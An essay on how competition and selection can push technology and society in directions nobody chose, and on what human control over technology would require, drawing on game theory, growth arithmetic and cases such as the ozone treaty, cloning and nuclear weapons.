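Trees in a dense forest grow tall because a short tree would stand in its neighbours' shade. If every tree were half as tall, the forest would catch the same sunlight and use far less wood. Yet the canopy rises over many generations, though neither the trees nor the forest have a plan. The world economy could likewise move in a direction nobody chose, without being an agent. This would only require some ways of producing, living or fighting to keep displacing others, whatever people think of the result.

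Competition among people can set a direction nobody chose through a race or through selection. In a race, each side acts because it thinks the other may, so a treaty or a piece of news that changes those beliefs can sometimes end the race quickly. Under selection, groups that decline an advantage grow more slowly than the rest or lose wars to them, so a shrinking share of the world lives as they do. Selection takes longer than a race, but it affects even people who pay no attention to their rivals.

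### A race between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each have resources worth 10, and each can adopt a dangerous new weapon. A state that adopts it loses 2 to spending and accidents. If only one state has the weapon, it can extort 5 from the other. In the table, A's result comes first.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refrains | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A adopts | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

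If B refrains, A gets 13 by adopting the weapon and 10 by refraining. If B adopts it, A gets 8 by adopting and 5 by refraining. A therefore does better by adopting the weapon, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 8 each, even if both governments understand the whole table and would prefer the 10 each they would get if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

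Not every dangerous technology starts a race. If adopting the weapon cost 6 instead of 2, a state that adopted it alone would get 9, less than the 10 it gets when both refrain. If both adopted it, each would get 4, and either would do better by giving it up.

Fear alone can also start a race. Suppose that adopting still costs 2 and the victim still loses 5, but most of that loss is wasted and the extorting state gains only 1. A state that adopts alone then gets 9, compared with 10 if both refrain, so neither wants the weapon if the other will refrain. But each still wants it if the other adopts, and a state should adopt if it thinks the chance that its rival will is more than one in four. An inspector who could prove that both were refraining would end this race. The same proof would not end the race in the original game, because there each state gains by adopting against a defenceless rival.

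Repeating the original game makes an agreement easier to sustain. If the states face the same choice every year, a state that breaks the agreement gains 3 in the first year, then loses 2 in each later year because its rival has adopted the weapon too. By the second year of retaliation, it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. This works only if the rival notices the breach and can still retaliate, so a weapon that could disarm the rival within a year would bring back the dilemma.

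### Selection in numbers

Suppose a group that holds 1 per cent of the world's resources adopts a practice that everyone else refuses, and as a result grows 1 per cent a year faster than the rest. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises 1 per cent a year, so it takes about 460 years to reach 1 to 1.

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 99% | Share after 20 years |
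| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 | 1.02% |
| 1% | 460 | 920 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 48 | 96 | 6.4% |
| 50% | 11 | 23 | 97% |

The last column shows what happens if the others take twenty years to notice the problem, argue about it and agree on a response. They have lost almost nothing by then if the advantage is 1 per cent, but if it is 50 per cent, hardly any of them are left to enforce the agreement.

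A faster loop of science, technology and growth can leave less time to respond. Suppose a society loses a third of its growth by refusing some technology. When others grow by 3 per cent a year, it grows by 2, a gap of 1 percentage point. If everything ran ten times as fast, the gap would be about 10 points, even though the share of growth lost would still be a third. Parliaments and treaty negotiations would probably not speed up as much.

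### Dafoe on military and economic rivalry

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that rivalry could explain why technology often seems to follow its own course. He called this theory military–economic adaptationism.

1. People can combine machines and institutions in many ways, and some combinations bring more wealth or military power than others.
2. Groups with more wealth and power can take land, trade and influence from groups with less.
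3. Groups under this pressure adopt the more powerful combinations or lose ground to those that do.
4. Over long periods, technology and society therefore move towards whatever brings wealth and power, even if most people would have preferred something else.

Dafoe does not think this makes the constructivists wrong, because much depends on the time scale. Over a few decades, cyclists could argue about wheels, and London could keep its parish electricity companies because lacking cheap power did not put it in imminent danger of conquest. Over centuries, competitive pressure is easier to see. Japan's rulers had kept most foreigners out for more than two hundred years when American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades the country had railways, conscription and a modern navy.

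The third premise has some statistical support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how fast nearly 160 countries adopted twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread more evenly among states. Changes in the distribution of power also tended to come before changes in the rate of adoption, though something else could have caused both.

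The explanation is a more elaborate version of the two-state game. A government hears from both the firms a new technology would hurt and the consumers it would help. It also knows that the technology would improve its chances in any dispute with another state. When states are closely matched, neither side is likely to back down, so extra strength is worth more. Even the firms then have less reason to resist the technology, because they too would suffer if their country lost.

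This supports Dafoe's claim about the speed of change more than his claim about its direction. Telephones spread faster under rivalry, but most people wanted telephones anyway. The fourth premise also risks becoming circular, since we could call any arrangement powerful just because it survived. Testing the premise would require measuring power separately from survival, as Milner and Solstad did, and finding technologies that spread even though the people who adopted them would have preferred a world without them.

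### When rivalry serves people

Competition has often given people things they wanted. Established industries tend to lobby against new technology, and a government with no foreign rivals can safely give in to them. Milner and Solstad quote the economic historian Douglass North, who credited competition among Europe's many small states with much of the continent's rise between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Without that competition, guilds and landowners in many places would have chosen ordinary Europeans' future for them.

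But the benefit of competition depends on what it takes to win. A baker wins customers by selling better bread, provided that the law stops him from attacking his rivals. There is no such law between states, and the same pressure can lead to very different results. In 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Soviet farms got tractors, but forced collectivisation also helped cause a famine that killed millions.

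### The rise of agriculture

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The term excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, as well as competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections and regulated markets. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad. Assadi's main example dates from about 10,000 years ago.

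Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. As their populations grew, they fought hunter-gatherers for land and usually won. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Even a small advantage would have been enough. If the number of farmers had grown just 0.1 per cent a year faster than the number of hunter-gatherers, a difference nobody at the time could have noticed, farmers would have gone from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 4,600 years.

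Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band that disliked farming could refuse to farm, but it could not stop farmers elsewhere from multiplying.

The example is plausible but not certain. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that nobody left a written account of not wanting to become a farmer. Skeletons can show that people's health got worse, but people might have accepted that in return for a store of grain or more surviving children. Most people today would not want to undo the change. But Assadi is asking what people would have chosen beforehand, because those who grow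 up in a way of life tend to approve of it.

Industry later transformed farming societies, so agriculture did not settle the future permanently. Assadi describes two ways competition could have a more permanent effect. Technology might one day stop improving, and the practices that were most competitive then could stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what people value, so that even if they later gained the power to choose, they would choose according to the new values.

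### How much ground a rich society can lose

Modern life seems to provide evidence against this worry. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than coal or gas, and people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Both choices probably put these countries at some competitive disadvantage, but nobody has conquered them as a result.

Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people live well above subsistence because output has grown faster than population. If technology eventually approaches physical limits while population keeps growing, the surplus will disappear. Second, technology has changed too fast for selection to work on institutions, but selection would have time to work if technology slowed down. A practice that needs 460 years to prevail has to stay advantageous the whole time, and few practices of the industrial age have come close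 to that.

The population argument is the weaker of the two. It assumes that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will keep having large families and that their children will stay in the group. In the interview, Assadi calls this an open question. He thinks the argument would be stronger if minds could run as computer programs, because anyone could then copy a mind, but he admits that this is very speculative.

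How long a society can refuse a change that its competitors have adopted depends on how much growth it gives up by refusing. A country that gives up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth can remain important for thousands of years, and its neighbours may well change their minds in that time. If it gives up 10 percentage points, even a rich country remains important for only a few decades.

### Bostrom on what evolution could eliminate

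In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether evolution might keep producing more complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything that people value. He argues that past progress gives us little reason to be confident that this won't happen, though he does not claim that it will.

He starts from the fact that people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. They evolved to want sex and to care for children, and with contraception these desires no longer lead to large families. Children also take about fifteen years to mature. Population therefore grows slowly enough for incomes to rise.

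Bostrom then supposes that technology removes these limits. His example is uploading, a hypothetical process that would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. An uploaded person could copy herself immediately, and each copy could do the same, so the population might double in days, faster than any economy could grow. Unless somebody restricted copying, incomes would fall until hardly anyone could afford another copy.

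In such a world, anyone who spent resources on things that did not help them compete would lose ground to those who did not. Bostrom describes two possible results. In one, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. If the most efficient combinations of modules are not conscious, the result is a rich and complex society with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the other, the workers are still conscious, but endless drudgery pays best, so friendship, humour and games disappear.

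Perhaps the weakest step is the assumption that the things we value would be a handicap. People have danced, joked and told stories through long periods of hard competition. One explanation is that such displays are hard to fake, so they show others that a person is healthy, clever or rich. Bostrom answers that future minds might reproduce without courtship and prove their qualities with less effort, just as bankers already look at a borrower's accounts rather than his suit. He also allows that minds much like ours may turn out to be the most efficient kind, in which case the first scenario would not happen. The premise therefore remains open, which is enough for his modest conclusion but not for a forecast.

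Bostrom also distinguishes between dying out and falling behind. In the example where a group's advantage is 1 per cent a year, suppose the rest of the world grows by 2 per cent a year. By the time the rest of the world's share has fallen to half, it is about 9,000 times richer than at the start. Bostrom would still count a continuing decline in share as a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Many people would probably be happy to accept this if their descendants could keep what they owned.

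### Whether selection favours cooperation

Selection sometimes rewards cooperation rather than ruthlessness. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that single cells combined into bodies, and people into tribes, cities and nations, partly because those that cooperated did better. But cooperation within a group, such as an army, can also make it a more formidable rival to other groups. Unless everyone eventually joins the same group, competition continues between larger groups.

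Tomasik also discusses Paul Christiano's argument that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both invest everything they have, neither outgrows the other, and the altruist can later spend her share on what she cares about.

Tomasik thinks altruism could survive in this way, but probably only as a minority value. Companies and selfish people can plan ahead too, and an egoist who expected to live for a billion years would be as patient as any altruist. He also doubts that cooperation among the powerful would protect those with nothing to offer in return. The altruist also has to stop investing at some point, and if her rivals are still investing then, she falls behind. The plan therefore works only if something eventually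 ends the competition or makes her share safe.

### Pueyo's firms without people

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, applies the idea of selection to companies. In his thought experiment, machines run the firms, engineers have already solved the technical problem of making machines pursue the goals people give them, and governments leave markets alone. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep. Put simply, his equation for the whole economy is:

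retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − wear on equipment − taxes

Firms that pay out less have more to reinvest, and Pueyo argues that this endangers owners as much as workers. Suppose that all firms earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. Ordinary firms pay 4 points of this to their owners and grow by 6 per cent. A few firms belong only to other firms, pay nothing to any person and grow by 10 per cent. If they start with 1 per cent of all capital, they hold half after about 124 years. In the end, firms sell mostly to one another to build more capacity, and output grows although it is of no use to anyone. Nobody has to program the machines to pursue growth, because firms that behave as if it were their goal outgrow the rest.

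The result depends heavily on the assumption that reinvested money always earns the same return. Many real companies pay dividends because they have run out of good projects, and one that kept the money anyway would earn less on it. New firms also need money from investors, who usually want a return. Governments make company law, so they can tax or forbid ownerless firms. Pueyo excludes this by assumption, although he also argues that reform would be hard, because globalisation limits what governments can do and nobody knows how to write rules for such varied software. His thought experiment is most useful as a warning to owners that competition alone does not guarantee them an income from their companies, and that they too depend on laws being enforced.

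Pueyo finds some hope in this, since rich people who are also at risk have a reason to support change. He favours degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy with more sharing. He also wants to change which firms succeed, for example by publishing audited scores of their social and environmental performance so that customers and governments can favour the better ones. This would change how competition selects firms, which is more promising than asking them to behave well when doing so makes them lose ground. But a shared interest in change is not enough to bring it about, since the two states in the adoption game reach an outcome that both have an interest in avoiding.

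### Three conditions that could stop the pressure

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could forbid a practice that brings a competitive advantage, and no rival state would gain by allowing it. Political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, but none has ever ruled the whole world. One might form by conquest or by consent, much as the American states replaced a loose confederation with a federal government in 1789. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take the United States or China from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. That last figure seems too high, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold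 relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative rise from 15 per cent would lead to about 75. Poorer countries with nuclear weapons might still keep their independence.

A world government would also be dangerous. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a global tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers could not see people living better in another country. A world government would have to last, too, since competition would resume if it broke up.

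Multilateral coordination avoids a central ruler. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day, everyone moved to the next spot. Anyone who found a stranger in his spot had a strong reason to object, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves.

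States have more trouble, for reasons that Assadi takes from James Fearon's work on the causes of war. A state often can't prove how strong it is without giving away military secrets. It also can't easily commit itself to keeping a deal. Suppose two states agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over territory. They could divide the land 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting, but the weaker state has to worry that its rival, now even stronger, will come back for the rest.

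Better technology might help states keep to treaties. They could hand over deposits that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But they would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote code for inspecting nuclear warheads that was meant to look honest but cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

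If defenders had a strong advantage over attackers, people would not need to agree, because a community could safely ignore its rivals. Some of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean are still hunter-gatherers, partly because for most of history farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. But defences against attack would not stop rivals from claiming unowned resources elsewhere, or keep a community's children from leaving for a richer one.

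### Whether the list is complete

Bostrom's list is shorter than Assadi's and leaves out defence. He argues that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A single country that taxed mindless efficiency and subsidised worthwhile lives would lose ground to countries that did not. It might even give up the policy in advance because it expected this, so that fear of selection starts a race. The singleton could be a government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces, so it largely overlaps with Assadi's first two conditions.

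Assadi thinks that an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three conditions fail, and he uses this to calculate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

If each condition has an even chance of holding when the ones before it fail, the minimum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, one would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80 per cent. Assadi argues that nobody can dismiss the possibility without being very confident about at least some of these conditions, though he does not defend any particular numbers. He also notes that the result is lower if people may die out, or lose power to machines, before competition runs its course.

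The formula gives a true minimum only if the list is complete, which it does not seem to be. Competition might lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. That would not be an evolutionary future by Assadi's definition, although in the interview he says he cares more about whether people have a real choice. The pressure could also be too weak to matter, as when refusing a practice means losing 0.1 per cent of growth a year and the practice is obsolete after fifty years. Or people with today's values might compete as hard as anyone and win without losing those values, as Christiano hopes. If there is an even chance that something like this happens when the three conditions fail, 12.5 per cent becomes about 6, which is still too high to ignore.

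Even if one of the conditions held, people might not get a future they would choose. Assadi points out that choosing the future also requires knowing a great deal about the long-run effects of present decisions. A world government without rivals could still bring about a future nobody wanted because its leaders could not foresee the effects of their policies.

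## What human control over technology would require

People who no longer had to compete would still have to decide what they wanted from technology and find a way to get it. Both are part of control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition also requires that success not be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway. Winning a lottery isn't control either, because the winner's next ticket will probably lose.

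On this definition, control does not have to mean giving orders. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who brings in a large harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. Similarly, people could direct every machine they own and still not get what they want.

### Four requirements

People in control have to be able to set goals and change them. A job applicant whom every employer turns down can look for work in another trade, retrain or retire early. If he could only keep sending the same application, he would have a goal but little control over his working life.

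To control technology, people also need a control loop, which is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature of an office, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and then measures again. A fault at any step can leave the office cold.

Even a working feedback loop needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A small heater cannot keep an office warm in a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however powerful the heater was. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), called this capacity requisite variety and showed that one can sometimes count it. Suppose a machine can develop 12 faults, and any given response produces a different result for each fault. An operator with only 3 responses must use at least one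 of them for 4 or more faults, so at least 4 results are possible. To get the same result every time, she needs at least 12 responses.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A boiler that could heat a building in a blizzard won't do so if someone has set it never to run at full power. Likewise, a government may have the legal power to close a factory but never use it, because the factory employs half a town.

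Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goal of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who try to deliver parcels on time, but they can have other goals and don't have to care about the company's growth. This requirement can conflict with the need for capacity. If the company dictates every turn, its drivers do as it wants but cannot find a way round a closed road. The company may have to let drivers choose the route if it wants to control when parcels arrive.

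### Who "we" are

In the 1960s the American government set out to put a person on the Moon, and succeeded with the help of up to 400,000 workers. Humanity as a whole has no government that could adopt such a goal. Its goals mostly emerge from what billions of people argue about, buy and imitate. It comes closest to setting goals deliberately through treaties and United Nations programmes, such as the Millennium Development Goals.

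Humanity meets some of the four requirements better than others. Sensing is often good, since scientists can measure the atmosphere, estimate the number of warheads in the world and track epidemics. Governments acting together could close almost any factory or laboratory, but they rarely agree to because their goals conflict and some want their rivals to be weaker.

Even a technology that works as its designers intended can leave other people with little control. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means to control machines, retells the story of Jessica, a composite character based on real victims. She is a teenager in a poor household who uses an old laptop, can't afford security software and has no time to learn about free alternatives. Intruders record her through the laptop's camera and microphone. Engineers had designed much of computer security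 for armies and large organisations with expert staff, and it may have met their needs quite well.

Cameras that help a government achieve its goals may prevent its citizens from achieving theirs. Anyone who claims that "we" are losing control of technology therefore has to specify whose control they mean, and over what.

### Lee's claim that people never had control

Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for forty years, argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that people cannot be losing control of technology because they never had it. He finds it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything.

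Lee rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every technology results from deliberate design. Programmers mostly recombine existing tools and code, and users then determine which results spread. He compares this to the French philosopher Alain's remark about Breton fishing boats, that builders copy the boats that come back, so the sea in effect determines the design. Technologies also change their users. Facebook alters people's habits, and those new habits affect how Facebook develops. Anyone who tries to steer this process therefore also changes the conditions they will have to respond to next.

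Lee therefore expects little from laws that constrain only the makers of technology. Privacy laws, for example, have produced long notices that people accept without reading. He thinks outlawing particular technologies will not work, and that we can at most hope to nudge the process, partly by educating users.

His evidence shows that designers do not control the details of what they make, but people may still control the results they care about. A Breton fisherman who wanted a boat that floated could reliably get one, even if no builder could explain the shape of its hull. This worked because the boats that sank were the ones nobody wanted. Competition between states or firms is more worrying, because a weapon can spread even if everyone would prefer a world without it.

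In response to claims like Lee's, Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in degrees and at different levels. Nobody has absolute control over anything, because any plan can fail. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock to another field without controlling each sheep. Some theorists would replace the idea of control with "attunement", which means observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead of commanding it. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who can reliably reach a goal this way is in control.

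Lee himself ends by saying that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. But a crew that can bring a supertanker into port by nudging it controls the ship, so the dispute is partly about what "control" means. The remaining question is whether nudges are strong and reliable enough to achieve a particular goal, and the answer can differ from one technology to the next.

### Hayek's case for an order nobody steers

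Lee regrets that people have so little control, but the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that a society could do better if nobody tried to steer it as a whole. His best-known example, from a 1945 essay, is the market for tin. If a mine fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users save tin in whatever way suits their own business. They do not need to know why it has become scarce. To do as well, a central planner would have to know what each user knows, much of which they have never written down.

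Ashby's idea helps to explain the market's advantage over central planning. A planning office has too few responses for everything that can go wrong in an economy, while a market has at least one for each trader. Hayek later extended the argument to new ideas. Nobody can foresee which will prove useful, so people allowed to try only what the authorities approve of will miss many of the best.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, treats undirected order as a form of control. Prices, laws and languages coordinate many people, although no one directs the result. Public policy is another form of control, which people use to correct the results when enough of them object.

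Hayek's argument works well for tin but badly for things without a price. People who bought a spray can in 1970 paid nothing for the damage its gas did to the ozone layer, so the price gave them no reason to use less of it. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices cannot deal with factory smoke or with some effects of cutting down forests. He objected to planning what everyone should produce, but not to general rules against particular harms. A market also gives more weight to the wishes of people who have more to spend, so the order that nobody steers may serve some people much better than others.

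The most persuasive version of Hayek's view is that people should leave most technology unsteered but keep the ability to stop serious harm. They would then need control over far fewer goals, but would still have to meet all four requirements for those goals.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Stopping serious harm is partly a problem of timing, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but the sensing step of the control loop fails because they do not know enough about the technology's effects to say what they should change. By the time they know, the intervention step fails because companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow".

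Collingridge thought control was possible despite his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma and neglect his remedies. Since people are bound to make mistakes about new technologies, he wanted them to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He was wary of projects with large units, long construction times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. If an electricity company plans to build a hundred small power stations and demand turns out to be half the forecast, it can stop after fifty. A company that has built one huge station has already paid for all of it, though each unit of its power may be cheaper if the forecast is right.

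He also described how a forecast can make itself come true. If planners expect demand for electricity to grow, they build more power stations to be safe. Customers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the planners conclude that they were right to build.

Collingridge thought that competition made mistakes harder to correct, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts could also make mistakes harder to correct. In the 1930s one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment, and his findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Regulators who relied on him were able to control exposure but based their decisions on wrong information. Genus and Stirling's main criticism is that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say but did not explain who they were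 or how they could gain influence over powerful organisations.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that industrial democracies have controlled many risks well. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists can predict much of what a new fuel-burning engine will emit before anyone sells it.

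Regulation still tended to come late. Governments made manufacturers clean up their cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article cautions that late regulation counts as a success only if the delay doesn't cause sudden or irreversible damage to nature. According to the article, control is harder when scientists have only just discovered how the harm occurs, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology has broad and poorly defined uses. AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions, since the same program can help a student with an essay or a criminal with a fraud.

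### Von Neumann on the pace of technology

Whether rules can catch up also depends on how fast the technology develops. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, took up this problem in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He observed that faster machines had mostly enlarged the area over which people could act rather than shortened the time they took, because human reactions and habits set the pace. A railway, for example, let a company do business across a continent in the time it had once needed for a province.

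For about a century and a half, this expansion gave people room to absorb the tensions that technology caused. Von Neumann thought this room had run out. Technology now affected the whole Earth, and a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could devise a defence.

He also argued against banning particular technologies, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long. He estimated that even military secrecy kept a discovery apart from open science for perhaps five years. A ban would have to apply worldwide, since any country that broke it could gain an advantage. But a world with an authority strong enough to enforce the ban would already have solved the international problems that made the ban seem necessary. He also doubted that people would accept such limits before a disaster.

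Von Neumann concluded that "for progress there is no cure". He put his hope in new political institutions and "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which is close to what Collingridge later recommended.

Some of his forecasts were wrong. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and expected people to be able to control the climate. He allowed for such errors, writing that most first guesses about the effects of technology are mistaken. His argument about pace does not depend on these forecasts. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, reads it as applying to far more than nuclear weapons. Nielsen agrees that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology has caused so far. He would otherwise leave the remaining problems to future generations, but he expects AI far more capable than people, which could create such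 problems much faster.

### How growth multiplies the cost of delay

A slow response matters more when the thing people are trying to control is growing quickly. Suppose it takes ten years to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and put it into effect. In that time, something that doubles every 20 years grows about 1.4-fold, while something that doubles every 2 years grows 32-fold.

If a technology becomes dangerous at a size of 100, people have to start their ten-year response early enough to stop it there. The last column of the table gives the technology's size when they have to start.

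| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Size at which to start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 1.4-fold | 71 |
| 10 years | 2-fold | 50 |
| 5 years | 4-fold | 25 |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 3 |
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | 0.1 |

If a technology grows slowly, people can wait to act until it is most of the way to the dangerous size, when they have probably seen some harm. If it doubles every two years, they have to start at 3 per cent of that size, when there may be no harm to see. Fast growth therefore makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the last chance to act comes while people still know little about the technology.

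To limit growth during the delay to 1.4-fold, people have to respond within half a doubling time. That allows ten years in the first row, but only one year for something that doubles every two years. Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of treaties and the United Nations may be an advantage, because it gives people time to check whether a new goal is a good one. This is sensible when the problem also develops slowly.

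People can respond faster if they decide in advance what to do. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because computer programs were trading with one another. Then an automatic rule halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. There was no time to meet and decide on a halt, but the exchange had already adopted the rule. Such rules work only if people know in advance what to measure and which response will help.

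### Five attempts at restraint

Past cases of restraint show which requirements people can meet in practice. They also help to answer whether people have ever given up a technology that offered a strong economic or military advantage, a question left open by the argument that competition prevents restraint.

| Case | What worked | What was missing or weak | Strong advantage given up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
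| Ozone treaty | all four requirements | speed | no |
| Human cloning | a widely shared goal | a binding worldwide rule | no |
| Nuclear power | capacity to prevent accidents | fit with wider health goals | mostly no |
| Nuclear weapons | inspections, limits on their spread | shared goals among rivals | rarely |
| Slowing AI in 2026 | some sensing | joint decision and intervention | no |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed a treaty in Montreal to cut CFC production, and every country eventually joined. Chin and colleagues cite this as a working control loop for humanity as a whole, because people sensed the damage,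 decided to act and intervened, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The governments also tightened their goals from the first cuts to a phase-out. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for substitutes, and members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so joining was in nearly everyone's interest. Scientists kept measuring, and in 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again.

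The Montreal Protocol counts against Lee's claim that outlawing particular technologies will not work, and against von Neumann's claim that a worldwide ban needs something like a world authority. But CFCs were unusually easy to separate from the rest of chemistry, manufacturers could make substitutes, and no country became poor or defenceless by giving them up. Even so, the treaty came thirteen years after the first warning.

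**Human reproductive cloning.** In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

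Most governments share the clear goal of preventing human cloning, but nobody has tested their capacity to enforce it against strong demand. Demand is weak because cloning would be dangerous for mother and child, most people who want children have better ways to have them, and, as Barnett and colleagues point out, a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The absence of human clones is therefore evidence that people can refuse a technology few of them want. The nearest test of enforcement came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sent him to prison, but only after the babies had been born.

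**Nuclear power.** Collingridge considered nuclear power one of the clearest examples of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it as a success. Severe accidents were too rare for engineers to learn much from them, but engineers could build several layers of protection into each plant, and regulators had only a small number of sites to watch, run by skilled staff. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed people to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and is projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By one estimate, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

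Whether this was a success depends on the goal. If the goal was safe reactors, people largely achieved it. But a country that closes reactors to protect health and burns more coal instead may lose more lives than it saves. Countries that restricted nuclear power also gave up some economic benefit, but the loss was small because they could use coal and gas instead.

**Nuclear weapons.** The Internet Governance Project holds that treaties and political institutions have kept nuclear risks under control. There is some evidence for this. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Most other countries promised under a 1968 treaty not to acquire them and let inspectors check. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when foreign threats were fading and its government was preparing to end white rule.

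The great powers gave up much less. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but the United States and Russia can still destroy each other. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments saw the danger, but neither would accept a period of weakness.

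The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because control has to work reliably and this success was partly luck. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, but another officer might have passed the warning on.

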